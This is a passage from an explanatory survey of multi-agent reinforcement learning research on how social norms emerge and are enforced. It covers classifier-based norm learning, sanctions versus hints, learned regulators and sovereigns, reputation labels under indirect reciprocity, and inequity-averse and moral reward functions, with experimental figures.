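- When 60 per cent of members were punishers and everyone was confident of this, silly rules brought no benefit. If signalling was expensive, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.
- When the share was the same but the agents were unsure of it, cheap silly rules helped. About 75 per cent of groups in which nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. A time step is long enough for each agent to have one important interaction on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived.
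- When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps. This is an advantage, since members lose by staying in such a group.

The rules must take few points to follow, or punishers will lose by staying in the group. Suppose a punisher loses 0.02 points each time it signals, it signals in every interaction, and one interaction in ten is important. It then loses 0.2 points for every important interaction. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.2 points on average from an important interaction. A member is the victim half the time, so its average gain is 0.1 points, and punishers lose more than they gain by staying. If signalling takes 0.0005 points instead, they lose 0.005 points for every important interaction, which is less than the 0.1 they gain.

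The two models are compatible but explain different benefits of silly rules. In the berry world, silly rules give agents practice at punishing, a skill they have to learn. Agents in this model already know how to punish, and they use silly rules to learn whether others will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether artificial agents that ignore such rules, such as self-driving cars among human drivers, could make it harder for people to judge how well the important ones are enforced.

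### Learning what the group forbids

Neither model explains how a group comes to forbid one thing rather than another. In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model, each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts from an image of another agent whether the group would punish that agent.

The training data cover every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another. A zap counts as disapproval, and not zapping counts as approval. Every agent receives all the records, including those of occasions it did not witness, as if gossip reached everyone instantly.

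Each classifier trains on a sample of these records in which zaps and non-zaps have equal total weight, so it can pick up a weak pattern. Suppose the group has equal numbers of grey and red agents, and others zap the grey ones on 6 per cent of occasions and the red ones on 4 per cent. Grey agents then make up a larger share of the zaps than of the non-zaps, so a classifier that uses only colour predicts disapproval for grey and approval for red, even though the group rarely zaps either.

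The agents also have an intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does:

- If an agent zaps another and its classifier predicts disapproval, it receives +α.
- If it zaps another and its classifier predicts approval, it receives −β.
- If it does not zap, it receives nothing.

In the main experiments, β is twice α. The reward encourages agents to zap grey neighbours more often and red ones less often. This makes the pattern clearer in the next batch of records, so a tendency that began by chance can grow into a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

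### A choice of crops and a choice of pollution

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Red berries give half the agents twice the reward of other colours, and green berries do the same for the rest, so the agents disagree about which colour to choose. Each agent would also rather eat than plant.

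The second game has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow only if one kind is much rarer than the other, so the agents have to choose one kind to remove, and enough of them have to spend time removing it.

In both games, an agent takes on the colour of what it last planted or cleaned. Agents that eat without working tend to turn grey. A first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while it is still marked removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. The designers do not decide which colours deserve punishment, unlike in the berry world of Köster and colleagues.

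Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with others that used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier. They ran the first game 20 times and the second 10 times. In the first game, agents with the classifier planted a single colour on more than half of the field on average, and in the second they concentrated on one kind of pollution. Groups with the classifier earned more in both games, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

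The improvement came from a change in whom the agents zapped rather than from less zapping. With the classifier, the total number of zaps was about the same in the first game and higher in the second. In the first game, an agent became more likely to be zapped if it was grey or had planted the second most common colour than if it had planted the most common one. A learner could therefore reduce its losses by planting the most common colour.

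This design solves the problem of who will punish by giving agents an internal reward for agreeing with the group, rather than a reward for zapping marked agents. Without that internal reward, agents would have only selfish reasons to zap, such as competition for berries, and these were not enough to produce cooperation in the comparison groups.

Groups did best when agents' classifiers learned from public records of everyone's sanctions. When each classifier learned only from the sanctions its own agent observed, groups still did better than those without a classifier. They probably did worse than groups with public records because each agent had far fewer examples to learn from.

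Later work applies similar ideas to agents built on language models. In *Normative Modules* (2024), an agent faces institutions that classify actions as acceptable or not, and learns which to trust by comparing their classifications with what the community sanctions. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can infer 48 deliberately arbitrary norms from a community's reactions. Agents can also learn a norm's content by watching experienced members of the group, as in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), though learning the norm does not explain why a selfish agent would comply with it.

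### When the group settles on a poor norm

The classifier learns from whatever the agents punish early in training, whether or not that punishment benefits the group. Some of this punishment may come from exploration and some from self-interest. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that agents might at first simply zap others that could compete for a visible berry, or others of a particular colour.

In some runs of the first game, the agents settled on blue, which none of them prefers. If a berry in an agent's favourite colour is worth 2 points and any other berry 1, an all-red or all-green field yields an average of 1.5 points per berry, since half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. An all-blue field yields only 1 point per berry. Switching from blue to red would raise the group's average by half without making anyone worse off.

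A single agent cannot bring about this change, because red berries grow slowly while they are rare and the others zap anyone who plants the wrong colour. Agents are motivated to punish with the group whether or not the norm is good, so punishment protects a blue norm as well as a red one. Populations in Puelma Touzel's model of traffic signals could get stuck on an inferior norm for a similar reason, although agents in that model did not punish deviations.

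The designers also stopped the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps, about a ninth of the training. From then on, each agent's classification of what the group disapproved of stayed the same even if the group's behaviour changed. This may make a poor norm harder to correct, but the group did worse when the classifiers kept learning. Its reward rose sharply at first and then declined.

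Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this decline. Agents sometimes punish cooperators because they explore at random, and once most agents cooperate, these mistakes may train the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved. Alternatively, the classifiers may lose the ability to recognise violations once there are no new examples to train on. The second explanation resembles what happened in Axelrod's metanorms game, where vengefulness could decline unnoticed once nobody defected.

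Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might always choose harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, because people also maintain such norms. An engineer who wanted agents to cooperate would need another way to ensure that the norm was good.

### Punishments, messages and hints

The agents described so far can show disapproval only by hurting each other. People often use words or a cold look instead. *Punish and Voice* compares punishment, messages and a combination of the two. Its simulated agents respond to messages because they have a motive to follow norms, and this motive becomes stronger or weaker as they observe how others behave. An ordinary reward learner lacks such a motive, so its designers must decide what a message is worth to it.

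Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, did this in a simulated pandemic. Each of 100 agents moves between its home, a park, a cafe and a vaccination clinic, and pursues goals such as resting or shopping. Thirty agents are infected at the start. A built-in norm forbids agents with symptoms from entering public places. The agents learn how to behave through Q-learning.

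Agents can respond to a violation in four ways. A sanction forces the violator into quarantine at home and takes 1 point from it. An explicit message ("tell") warns the violator that it may be punished. An expressed emotion makes it feel guilty immediately, and a hint does the same but also warns it indirectly. Agents that witness one of these responses can also learn from it.

Tzeng and colleagues compared five societies, averaging the results over 20 runs. In each of the four with communication, agents responded in 38 per cent of cases. In one of these four, every response was a sanction. In the other three, agents used sanctions in 20 per cent of cases and a gentler response in 18 per cent.

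| At the end of the simulation | No response | Sanctions only | Sanctions and emotions | Sanctions and explicit messages | Sanctions and hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46% | 78% | 67% | 76% | 98% |
| Dead | 41% | 20% | 29% | 21% | 2% |
| Vaccinated | 82% | 37% | 33% | 35% | 94% |
| Infected agents staying at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Average goal satisfaction | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

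Tzeng and colleagues consider a norm established when more than 90 per cent of agents follow it. By this standard, staying at home when infected became a norm in all four societies with communication. The norm emerged sooner with emotions or hints than with explicit messages or sanctions alone. The society with hints also had the best results on every measure in the table.

Compared with sanctions alone, adding explicit messages made almost no difference and adding emotions led to more deaths, so the results do not show that words work better than punishment. Only hints brought a large improvement, and this may be due to how the designers modelled them. A message changes only what the agent expects to happen, and an emotion changes only its immediate reward, but a hint does both. Although Tzeng and colleagues gave the societies equal amounts of communication, each hint could influence a learner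 in more ways.

Sanctions may also have discouraged vaccination. The vaccination rate was 82 per cent in the society without any response and 37 per cent in the one with sanctions only. One likely reason is that even healthy agents risked quarantine by going to get vaccinated. The clinic is among the places that agents with symptoms must avoid, and agents mistakenly see symptoms in a healthy agent 20 per cent of the time.

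In the society with hints, vaccination passed the 90 per cent threshold, although no rule required it. Tzeng and colleagues call this an emergent norm, but they explain that agents vaccinated because they found it to be in their interest. Vaccination is a common habit rather than a norm if nobody disapproves of those who refuse.

The speed at which the agents came to agree is also hard to generalise. They shared the parameters of a single policy, so what one agent learned was immediately available to all. Agents that learn separately would probably take longer to agree. The agents also understood every signal correctly and never lied. Without these assumptions, hints would lose the most effectiveness, because a cold look is easier to misread than a plain warning.

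## Enforcement by an authority or through public reputation

Agents rarely punish one another unless they gain by it, and in some settings punishment would also be dangerous. If a self-driving car overtakes recklessly to save a few seconds, another car can hardly retaliate without putting passengers at risk. Cheang (2023) uses this example in *A Centralized Norm Synthesis and Norm Enforcement Framework* to argue for an outside authority where designers can neither rely on the agents' goodwill nor let them harm each other. Another option is a public record of conduct, which lets agents refuse to help those with a bad reputation.

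### A sovereign chosen by vote

In *Escaping the State of Nature*, William Long turns Hobbes's argument into additions to a learning algorithm. Four agents start in the corners of a 4-by-4 grid and move in turn. Every square an agent enters becomes its territory, and on each turn it receives 1 point per square it holds. An agent that enters another's territory gains 10 points, and the owner loses 25.

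Long adds three mechanisms to ordinary Q-learning, including "opponent learning awareness". Whenever an agent learns from a move, the other three agents make the same adjustment to their own estimates, as if they had been in its position. This is closer to pooling experience than to empathy, which Long compares it to. Each agent learns from four times as many moves, and the agents' policies become more alike.

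The second mechanism is a vote after every four moves, in which each agent can "defer" to a sovereign. If at least three of the four agents defer, all of them must stay where they are and farm until the next vote. Otherwise they go on moving.

The third is a reward from the sovereign. After a successful vote, every agent receives a bonus (10 points in the thesis's formula, 15 in its experiment) and learns as if it had voted in favour. After a failed vote, the agents that voted in favour lose 10 points and the others lose nothing.

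While this sovereign rules, nobody can invade, so it governs by regimentation rather than by sanctions. The only penalty falls on agents that vote to submit when too few others do, which represents Hobbes's warning that anyone who disarms alone becomes prey. A vote to submit is decisive only if exactly two others vote the same way. If fewer do, the agent loses 10 points, so it needs some confidence in the others before it can expect to gain by submitting.

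Long ran the game three times for 250,000 steps. Ordinary Q-learners improved slowly and erratically, and their combined score rose above zero only occasionally. The agents with the three additions soon learned to defer reliably, and invasions fell to zero.

Some of this peace follows from the rules, because a successful vote makes invasion impossible. The agents learned to vote for the sovereign but did not learn to leave their neighbours alone when free to invade. The comparison was also uneven, because ordinary Q-learners could vote and collect the bonus but the program did not let them learn from it. Long tested all three additions together, so his results do not show whether that feedback alone would have been enough.

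He also paired the trained agents with each other to find out what kind of dilemma the game is. In about two thirds of 15 trials it was a stag hunt, in which a player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. This fits a reading of Hobbes in which the sovereign only has to assure people that others will keep the peace too. But Long points out that the game can become a Prisoner's Dilemma if the reward for invading is larger or the loss from being invaded is smaller. The stakes could also be small, as in the one trial he reports in full, where two cooperative agents earned less than 1 per cent more than two selfish ones.

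### A regulator that learns which limit to set

Cheang makes the authority a learning agent in its own right. In his "norm-enhanced Markov game", five selfish players take turns drawing on a common stock, up to 1,500 units per turn. After each round of five turns, a stock of R units grows by

ΔR = 0.3 × R × (1 − R / 50,000)

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, where it regains 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player. If all five players take the maximum, they remove 7,500 units per round and would empty a stock of that size in the fifth round.

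The regulator and the players act in a loop:

1. At the start of each period, usually 100 turns, the regulator observes how much stock is left. It also observes the ratio of regrowth to consumption, both for the latest period and over a longer stretch.
2. It raises or lowers a limit on consumption per turn, and a multiplier λ that determines the fine.
3. The players take their turns. Each sees the stock, the limit and the multiplier before deciding how much to take, and learns from what it keeps after any fine.
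4. At the end of the period, the regulator receives a reward proportional to the combined consumption of all players, and learns from it.

A player who takes c units when the limit is l pays a fine of (c − l) × (λ + 1). If the limit is 500 and λ is 1, a player who takes 700 pays 400 and keeps 300, which is less than the 500 it could have kept by complying. In general, a player who exceeds the limit by x units keeps l − λx, so complying is the best choice whenever λ is above zero.

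This holds only if the authority catches every violation, as it did in all of Cheang's experiments. If it catches a share p of them, the fine deters only when p × (λ + 1) exceeds 1. Even at λ = 3, the highest multiplier he allowed, the authority would have to catch more than a quarter of violations.

Cheang ran each version ten times. Without a regulator, the players consumed 21,252 units per episode, hardly more than the average starting stock of 20,000. With a regulator, they consumed 512,459 units and kept 453,683 after fines. Their consumption was about two thirds of the roughly 750,000 units that a stock held at its most productive level would yield over a full episode of 200 rounds.

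The regulator learned to lower the limit when the stock shrank and raise it when the stock recovered. The players learned to take roughly the limit rather than staying below it, and they typically missed it by about 100 units in either direction. They therefore kept breaking the rule late in training and lost about 11 per cent of their consumption in fines. The stock usually survived anyway, because overshoots and undershoots cancelled out. In some episodes it ran out, when players overshot a limit that was already too high and the regulator could not lower the limit in time.

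### Frequent changes and heavy fines

Cheang then varied how often the regulator could change the rule. In a separate experiment, he fixed the multiplier and let the regulator set only the limit.

| Version | Units consumed per episode | Units left after fines |
|---|---|---|
| Rule changes every 50 turns | 609,520 | 537,525 |
| Rule changes every 100 turns | 512,459 | 453,683 |
| Rule changes every 200 turns | 378,015 | 311,340 |
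| Rule changes every 500 turns | 271,586 | 259,227 |
| Every 100 turns, multiplier fixed at 0.5 | 324,032 | 229,781 |
| Every 100 turns, multiplier fixed at 1 | 414,934 | 370,120 |
| Every 100 turns, multiplier fixed at 2 | 507,438 | 463,129 |
| Every 100 turns, multiplier fixed at 3 | 531,076 | 524,033 |

A regulator that acts more often gets more practice and can correct a bad limit sooner. Long periods also exaggerated the difference, because an episode with an exhausted stock continued until the period ended, leaving players with many turns in which their actions had no effect. The figure for changes every 50 turns is a peak, after which consumption dropped by about a third. Cheang suspects the learning algorithm became unstable.

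Every multiplier in the table makes compliance the best choice, so the differences between them must come from learning. A player who exceeds the limit by 100 units ends up only 50 units worse off than if it complied when the multiplier is 0.5, which is easy to miss, but 300 units worse off when it is 3. Players also lost less to fines in total at higher multipliers, about 7,000 units per episode at 3 compared with 94,000 at 0.5, because they broke the rule less. A regulator that could also adjust the multiplier did no better than one with a fixed multiplier of 2 or 3.

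In a 2025 follow-up, *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman recommend frequent rule changes and heavy fines. They base this on the same comparisons, so the paper adds no independent evidence. They also caution that even heavier fines might not help. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 282,000 units when the rule changed every 500 turns.

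### What the authority sees and whom it serves

Cheang's regulator needs only a few totals to choose a limit. Fining violators also requires measuring what every player takes on every turn, which the environment does without error and without using any resources. Long's sovereign is also part of the environment, so it too can force every agent to obey without using any resources. Both designs therefore leave out much of what makes enforcement hard when agents have to do it themselves.

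The designers also decided whose interests the authority would serve. Cheang's regulator earns more when the players consume more, so it gains by keeping the stock productive. It gains nothing by sharing the stock out fairly, though this hardly matters when the players all follow one policy. The fines in Cheang's game disappear. A regulator that earned a share of them would gain when players broke the rule, and might set limits they were bound to exceed. In the AI Economist, an earlier simulation that inspired some of his ideas, a learning planner taxes the agents' incomes and divides the revenue equally among them.

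Hobbes believed that a good sovereign's power depends on the prosperity of its subjects. Neither simulation tests this, since neither authority can enrich itself at its subjects' expense.

Some of the order in these societies emerges from learning. Cheang's regulator learned to tighten the limit when the stock was low, and his players learned to stay close to it. But Cheang supplied the form of the rule, perfect detection, the power to collect fines and a regulator with a stake in the common good. His results are good evidence that selfish learners respond to a well-designed institution, but they do not explain how such learners would create one. Long's agents choose their sovereign, but only from a ballot that he built into the game and with a bonus for choosing it.

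### Labels that others act on

Under indirect reciprocity, an agent that helps someone can expect a reward from a third party who knows what it did. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up c points to give a recipient a larger benefit b. In the experiments, c is 1 and b is 10.

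Every agent has a public label, good or bad. After an encounter, an observer gives the donor a new label based on the donor's action and the recipient's label. Researchers in this field call the rule for assigning labels a social norm. With four possible cases and two labels, there are 16 norms. The table shows the donor's new label under four of them.

| The donor | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image Score | Shunning |
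|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| helps a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| refuses a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Suppose four agents, Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora, all start with good labels under Stern Judging. Ben, Carl and Dora are discriminators, which means they help good agents and refuse to help bad ones.

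1. Ann refuses to help Ben. She saves 1 point, and her label turns bad.
2. Carl meets Ann and refuses to help her, so she misses out on 10 points. Carl saves 1 point and stays good, because Ann was bad.
3. Ann helps Dora. She pays 1 point, and her label turns good again.
4. Ben meets Ann and helps her, and she gains 10 points.

Carl's refusal to help Ann is a sanction, but unlike a zap, it saves him a point. If he had helped her, his own label would have turned bad. Stern Judging thus serves the same function as Axelrod's metanorm, because an agent that spares an offender becomes an offender too.

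Under Image Score or Shunning, Carl would have been labelled bad for refusing Ann. The next discriminator to meet him would then have refused him and been labelled bad too, so a single offence could give bad labels to many agents that had only followed the rule. Under Simple Standing, Carl keeps his good label whether or not he helps Ann.

### Why selfish learners often ignore labels

A donor pays for helping at once. The return comes later and from somebody else, and only if others pay attention to labels. With random pairing, agents are donors and recipients equally often, so a label lasts for one chance of receiving help on average. If a share d of the population are discriminators and the rest never help, a good label is worth d × b, and helping a good agent pays only when

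d × b > c

If helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 10, more than 10 per cent of agents must be discriminators for learners to keep helping. If the recipient gets only 2 points, more than half must be. Below these shares, a learner that tries helping loses points and stops.

This may be why early results were discouraging. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a reputation mechanism alone does not lead learners to cooperate, although it can when combined with intrinsic rewards. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents also defected when they had only reputations.

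*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026), a summary of a doctoral project, argues that outcomes depend heavily on how the agents learn and what they observe. It reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. Each agent sees its own reputation label and its partner's. The population learned to cooperate under the labelling rules Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but collapsed into mutual defection under Image Score, Shunning and a rule that labels everyone bad.

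In the populations that succeeded, discriminators and defectors competed at first. Once there were enough discriminators, the other agents quickly became discriminators too, as the inequality above suggests. This tipping point required fewer discriminators under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing.

Learners therefore have to discover the value of a good label before defection takes over. Chiva Gil compared several learning algorithms under Stern Judging, with benefits from about two to eight times the cost. Populations were more likely to reach cooperation if updates were partly random, and if their size depended on how often the agent had taken that action in that situation. Randomness may help by carrying a population past the tipping point.

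Chiva Gil also considers the agents' observations crucial but gives no separate figures for them. They probably matter because a Q-learner's estimate for an action includes the value of the observation that follows. An agent that can see its own label can learn that being good is worth more than being bad, which raises its estimate for helping. An agent that can't see its label can't tell the two outcomes apart, so it learns only that helping reduces its immediate reward.

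The agents of Smit and Santos do not see their own labels, but they don't have to discover which past action brought them help, because the designers built that connection into the learning rule. An agent that receives help credits the benefit to its last action as a donor, which is normally the action that earned its present label. With the paper's learning rate of 0.1 and an initial estimate of zero, an agent's estimate of the value of helping falls to −0.1 when it helps and then rises to 0.91 when it receives help.

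Labels can also change how agents learn from one another. In the model in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation adjusts how much weight an agent gives to different sources of information. Cooperation spreads because agents take in social information differently, rather than because they are directly rewarded for cooperating.

### Fairness between groups

A norm can support cooperation and still exclude some agents. Smit and Santos divided 50 Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5, and let agents see whether a partner belonged to their own group. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. They ran each simulation 50 times, for 250,000 encounters each time, with occasional errors in acting and labelling.

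When observers applied Stern Judging to everyone, cooperation and fairness were both high. When they used Stern Judging within groups and Image Score between groups, some populations were still fair, but in many others only the majority group benefited from cooperation.

Group size can explain why the minority loses. If agents help only their own group, a majority agent meets a possible helper in 44 of 49 encounters and a minority agent in only 4 of 49. Fairness is then about 0.09, even though both groups treat their own members equally well. Cooperation between groups probably broke down because Image Score gives a bad label even to agents with a good reason for refusing to help.

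### A governor that chooses the norm

*Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) combines authority with reputation. A governor decides which of the 16 norms the population will use to assign labels, but does not fine anyone.

Each of the 100 agents in the population always helps, never helps or discriminates. At each step, one agent may copy a more successful strategy or switch at random. The governor is the only reinforcement learner. It observes a sample of encounters, picks a norm and receives a reward equal to the current rate of cooperation.

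The governor sees agents' actions but not their strategies, so it can learn little from a single action about which norm the population needs. An agent that refuses to help a bad recipient may be a discriminator or may never help anyone, and one that helps a good recipient may be a discriminator or may help everyone.

Pires and colleagues trained governors that observed 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 encounters per step, and tested them on every possible mixture of the three strategies. Cooperation generally rose with the number of encounters observed, though not with every increase. With one encounter per step, the governor sustained cooperation from only a narrow range of starting mixtures and used the same norm for very different populations. With 1,000, it sustained cooperation from a wider range, adapted the norm more closely to the population and more often chose norms that earlier research had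 found to support cooperation.

Even 1,000 observations brought no improvement when nearly all agents either always helped or never did. No norm can influence such a population directly, because only discriminators act on labels. Agents that never help avoid the cost of helping and still receive help from those that always do, so others tend to imitate them whatever the governor decides.

Universal defection also made the governor harder to train. Once the population was close to that state, it stayed there for long periods, and the governor's experience became too uniform to learn from. Training on several populations in parallel gave the governor more varied experience and led to more cooperation on average.

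These experiments assume that everyone agrees on who is good. In the underlying model, agents can hold private opinions and align them through gossip, by copying each other's labels. After each agent has copied once on average, about 37 per cent of the original disagreement remains. Where opinions differ, an observer who thinks well of the recipient can mistake a justified refusal for an offence. The governor in the experiments did not face this problem, because gossip continued until everyone agreed.

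### Refusing to play at all

Agents that can choose their partners can avoid a defector instead of meeting it and refusing to help. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents with random partners quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate. When agents could choose, different strategies dominated in turn, and after about 15,000 episodes most agents cooperated. Each condition had 14 runs, and the contrast is good evidence that partner choice led to the cooperation.

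Avoidance works by reducing how often an agent plays. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, an agent cannot turn down a partner that selects it, so a defector can still choose a victim for ten rounds. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, it could earn 40 points by exploiting a cooperator in all ten rounds. But if a cooperator chooses another cooperator and three more cooperators choose it, it plays 40 rounds and earns 120 points.

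Avoiding a defector, like zapping one, is a sanction only if the population shares a rule about whom to treat this way. An agent that avoids defectors only because it earns more reward with cooperators is simply choosing a better partner.

Letting agents choose their partners can also make a society harder to govern. VentureBeat describes a preprint in which 50 learning agents played a game that rewards following the same convention. The experimenters then added agents with a fixed strategy to influence the others. Agents that could choose their partners kept their existing norm. In a second game, agents with this choice paired almost exclusively with those that had cooperated before. The researchers conclude that free choice of partners stabilises cooperation but makes behaviour harder to influence or regulate from outside. An authority trying to replace a harmful norm would probably meet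 the same resistance.

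## Values built into the reward

Designers can add a motive to an agent's own reward, as the intrinsic term m_i. This motive applies whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a fine works only while somebody imposes it and a bad label only while others act on it. The resulting behaviour depends on the game and the rest of the population, and is sometimes far from what the designer intended.

### Guilt and envy as numbers

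Many people dislike being worse off than others, and some also dislike being better off. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put both feelings into a formula. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. With N agents, the utility of agent i is

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

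where both sums run over all the other agents j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of agent i, and the second how far agent i is ahead of others. Hughes and colleagues treat the first term as a simple model of envy, with weight α, and the second as a simple model of guilt, with weight β.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a player who exploits a cooperator ends up 4 points ahead, so guilt reduces the player's reward to 4 − 4β. If β is above 0.25, this is less than the 3 points for cooperating. Guilt has no effect against a defector, where defecting still yields 1 instead of 0. A player with this much guilt therefore does best to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Envy does not reduce the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and it makes being exploited worse. It can help only where the envious player can reduce the other's lead, such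 as by imposing a fine.

In a Markov game, rewards arrive at different steps. An agent that has just eaten an apple would always be "ahead" of one that ate a moment earlier, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade with time:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second number that controls the fading. If γλ is 0.95, an apple still counts for 0.6 after ten steps. Every agent can see everyone's totals.

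Because the agent is penalised for its lead at every step, even a small weight adds up. If nobody else is eating, one apple brings a total guilt penalty of β × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …), or 20β. At β = 0.05, that cancels the whole value of the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

### Why guilt helps in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested both motives with five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river for water. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. Agents can clear it with a cleaning beam, but the river is away from the field, so they can't eat while they clean. Harvest is a version of Perolat and colleagues' commons game.

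An apple is worth 1 point in both games. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent that imposes the fine. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games despite having this beam. The two motives had very different effects:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning | Small improvement |
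| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent that stays in the field loses reward because it gets ahead of the others. The quickest way to reduce this loss is to clean, because cleaning creates apples for the others to eat. In Harvest, the agent would have to harvest less instead. Its lead over the others changes from moment to moment depending on where the apples are, so guilt is a poor guide to whether it is overharvesting.

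Envy gives agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead. In Harvest, those are usually the agents eating too fast, and they are fined while they are doing it. In Cleanup, a fine may make an agent try something else, but it does not make cleaning more attractive.

A simplified calculation by Hughes and colleagues for large groups adds a second reason. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns less, c, and that a share q of the group cooperates. The defector is d − c ahead of each cooperator, so its guilt comes to β × q × (d − c). Cooperating is the better choice when this exceeds the d − c that defecting gains, which means when

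β × q > 1

With a weight of 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating. The weight can be this large because it represents all the guilt that a lead causes over time. According to Hughes and colleagues, Cleanup meets this condition because its agents learn to cooperate first, whereas in Harvest they first learn to overharvest. Envy requires agents to learn to defect first, since there must be someone to fine.

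Guilt and envy both seem to work by giving early warning, because they come almost at once, while the damage from overharvesting or a dirty river comes later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the timing of the signal changed.

Envy also addresses second-order free-riding. An envious agent gives up 1 point to fine another, but the fine closes a gap that would otherwise keep lowering its reward. This policing is wasteful, however, because each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and the envious groups lost much of their harvest this way.

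Smaller tests put two agents in separate rooms. In one test, an agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed the remaining apples from the other's room. Envious agents pressed it although they gained no apples, which shows that envy has little to do with protecting apples. In another test, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away their own apples. A selfish agent has no reason to press either button.

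### Moral rewards in pairs

Envy and guilt depend on how payoffs are divided, but moral rules can also concern the act itself. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares rewards of both kinds. Its moral agents are Q-learners that learn from a moral reward instead of the game's payoff. The table applies each reward to the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. In each pair of numbers, the first is the reward for cooperating and the second is the reward for defecting.

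| Agent | Moral reward | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector | Result against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | 6 or 5 | 5 or 4 | The selfish agent exploits it |
| Duty-based | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the last round, otherwise 0 | 0 or −5 | 0 or 0 | The selfish agent exploits it |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 or 0 | 5 or 0 | The selfish agent exploits it |
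| Equality | 1 − (gap between payoffs ÷ sum of payoffs) | 1 or 0.4 | 0.4 or 1 | Both defect |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness (scaled to 1) | 1 or 0.2 | 0.7 or 0.5 | The selfish agent exploits it |

The table largely explains what the agents learned. Tennant and colleagues ran every pairing 100 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. The utilitarian, duty-based, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with one another in every run. A selfish partner exploited them in every run, but they kept cooperating. Cooperating with a selfish partner is the right choice by the utilitarian agent's own standard, because the pair earns 5 points in total when one exploits the other and only 4 when both defect.

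The duty-based agent receives zero reward against a persistent defector whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no incentive to cooperate. It may have done so only because of how the program breaks ties. Duty-based agents with a slightly different program might therefore be harder to exploit.

Only the equality agent protected itself, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. For the same reason, two equality agents defected in half of their runs, and an equality agent exploited the other moral agents in 15 to 20 per cent of runs. In longer runs, the equality agent slowly learned to cooperate. Adding an equal share of kindness made it cooperative from the start but, as the last row of the table suggests, also removed its defence.

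Selfish agents exploited moral ones less often in two other games. They did so in 56 to 57 per cent of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and in at most 43 per cent in the Stag Hunt. These percentages probably reflect incomplete learning as well as temptation. In the Stag Hunt, a player facing a steady cooperator earns 5 by cooperating and only 4 by defecting, so a selfish agent that exploited its partner also lowered its own payoff. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, defecting against a steady cooperator earns 5 and cooperating earns 4, yet the selfish agent cooperated with its moral partner in over 40 per cent of runs.

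### A duty that leads agents to choose defectors

In their later work on mixed populations, Tennant and colleagues let agents choose their partners, which an agent in a pair cannot do. At the start of each of 30,000 episodes, each of the 16 agents saw the others' last moves and picked a partner for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. There were nine types of agent: the selfish one, four moral ones (without the mixed type) and four antisocial opposites of the moral ones, such as an agent that tries to minimise the joint payoff. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

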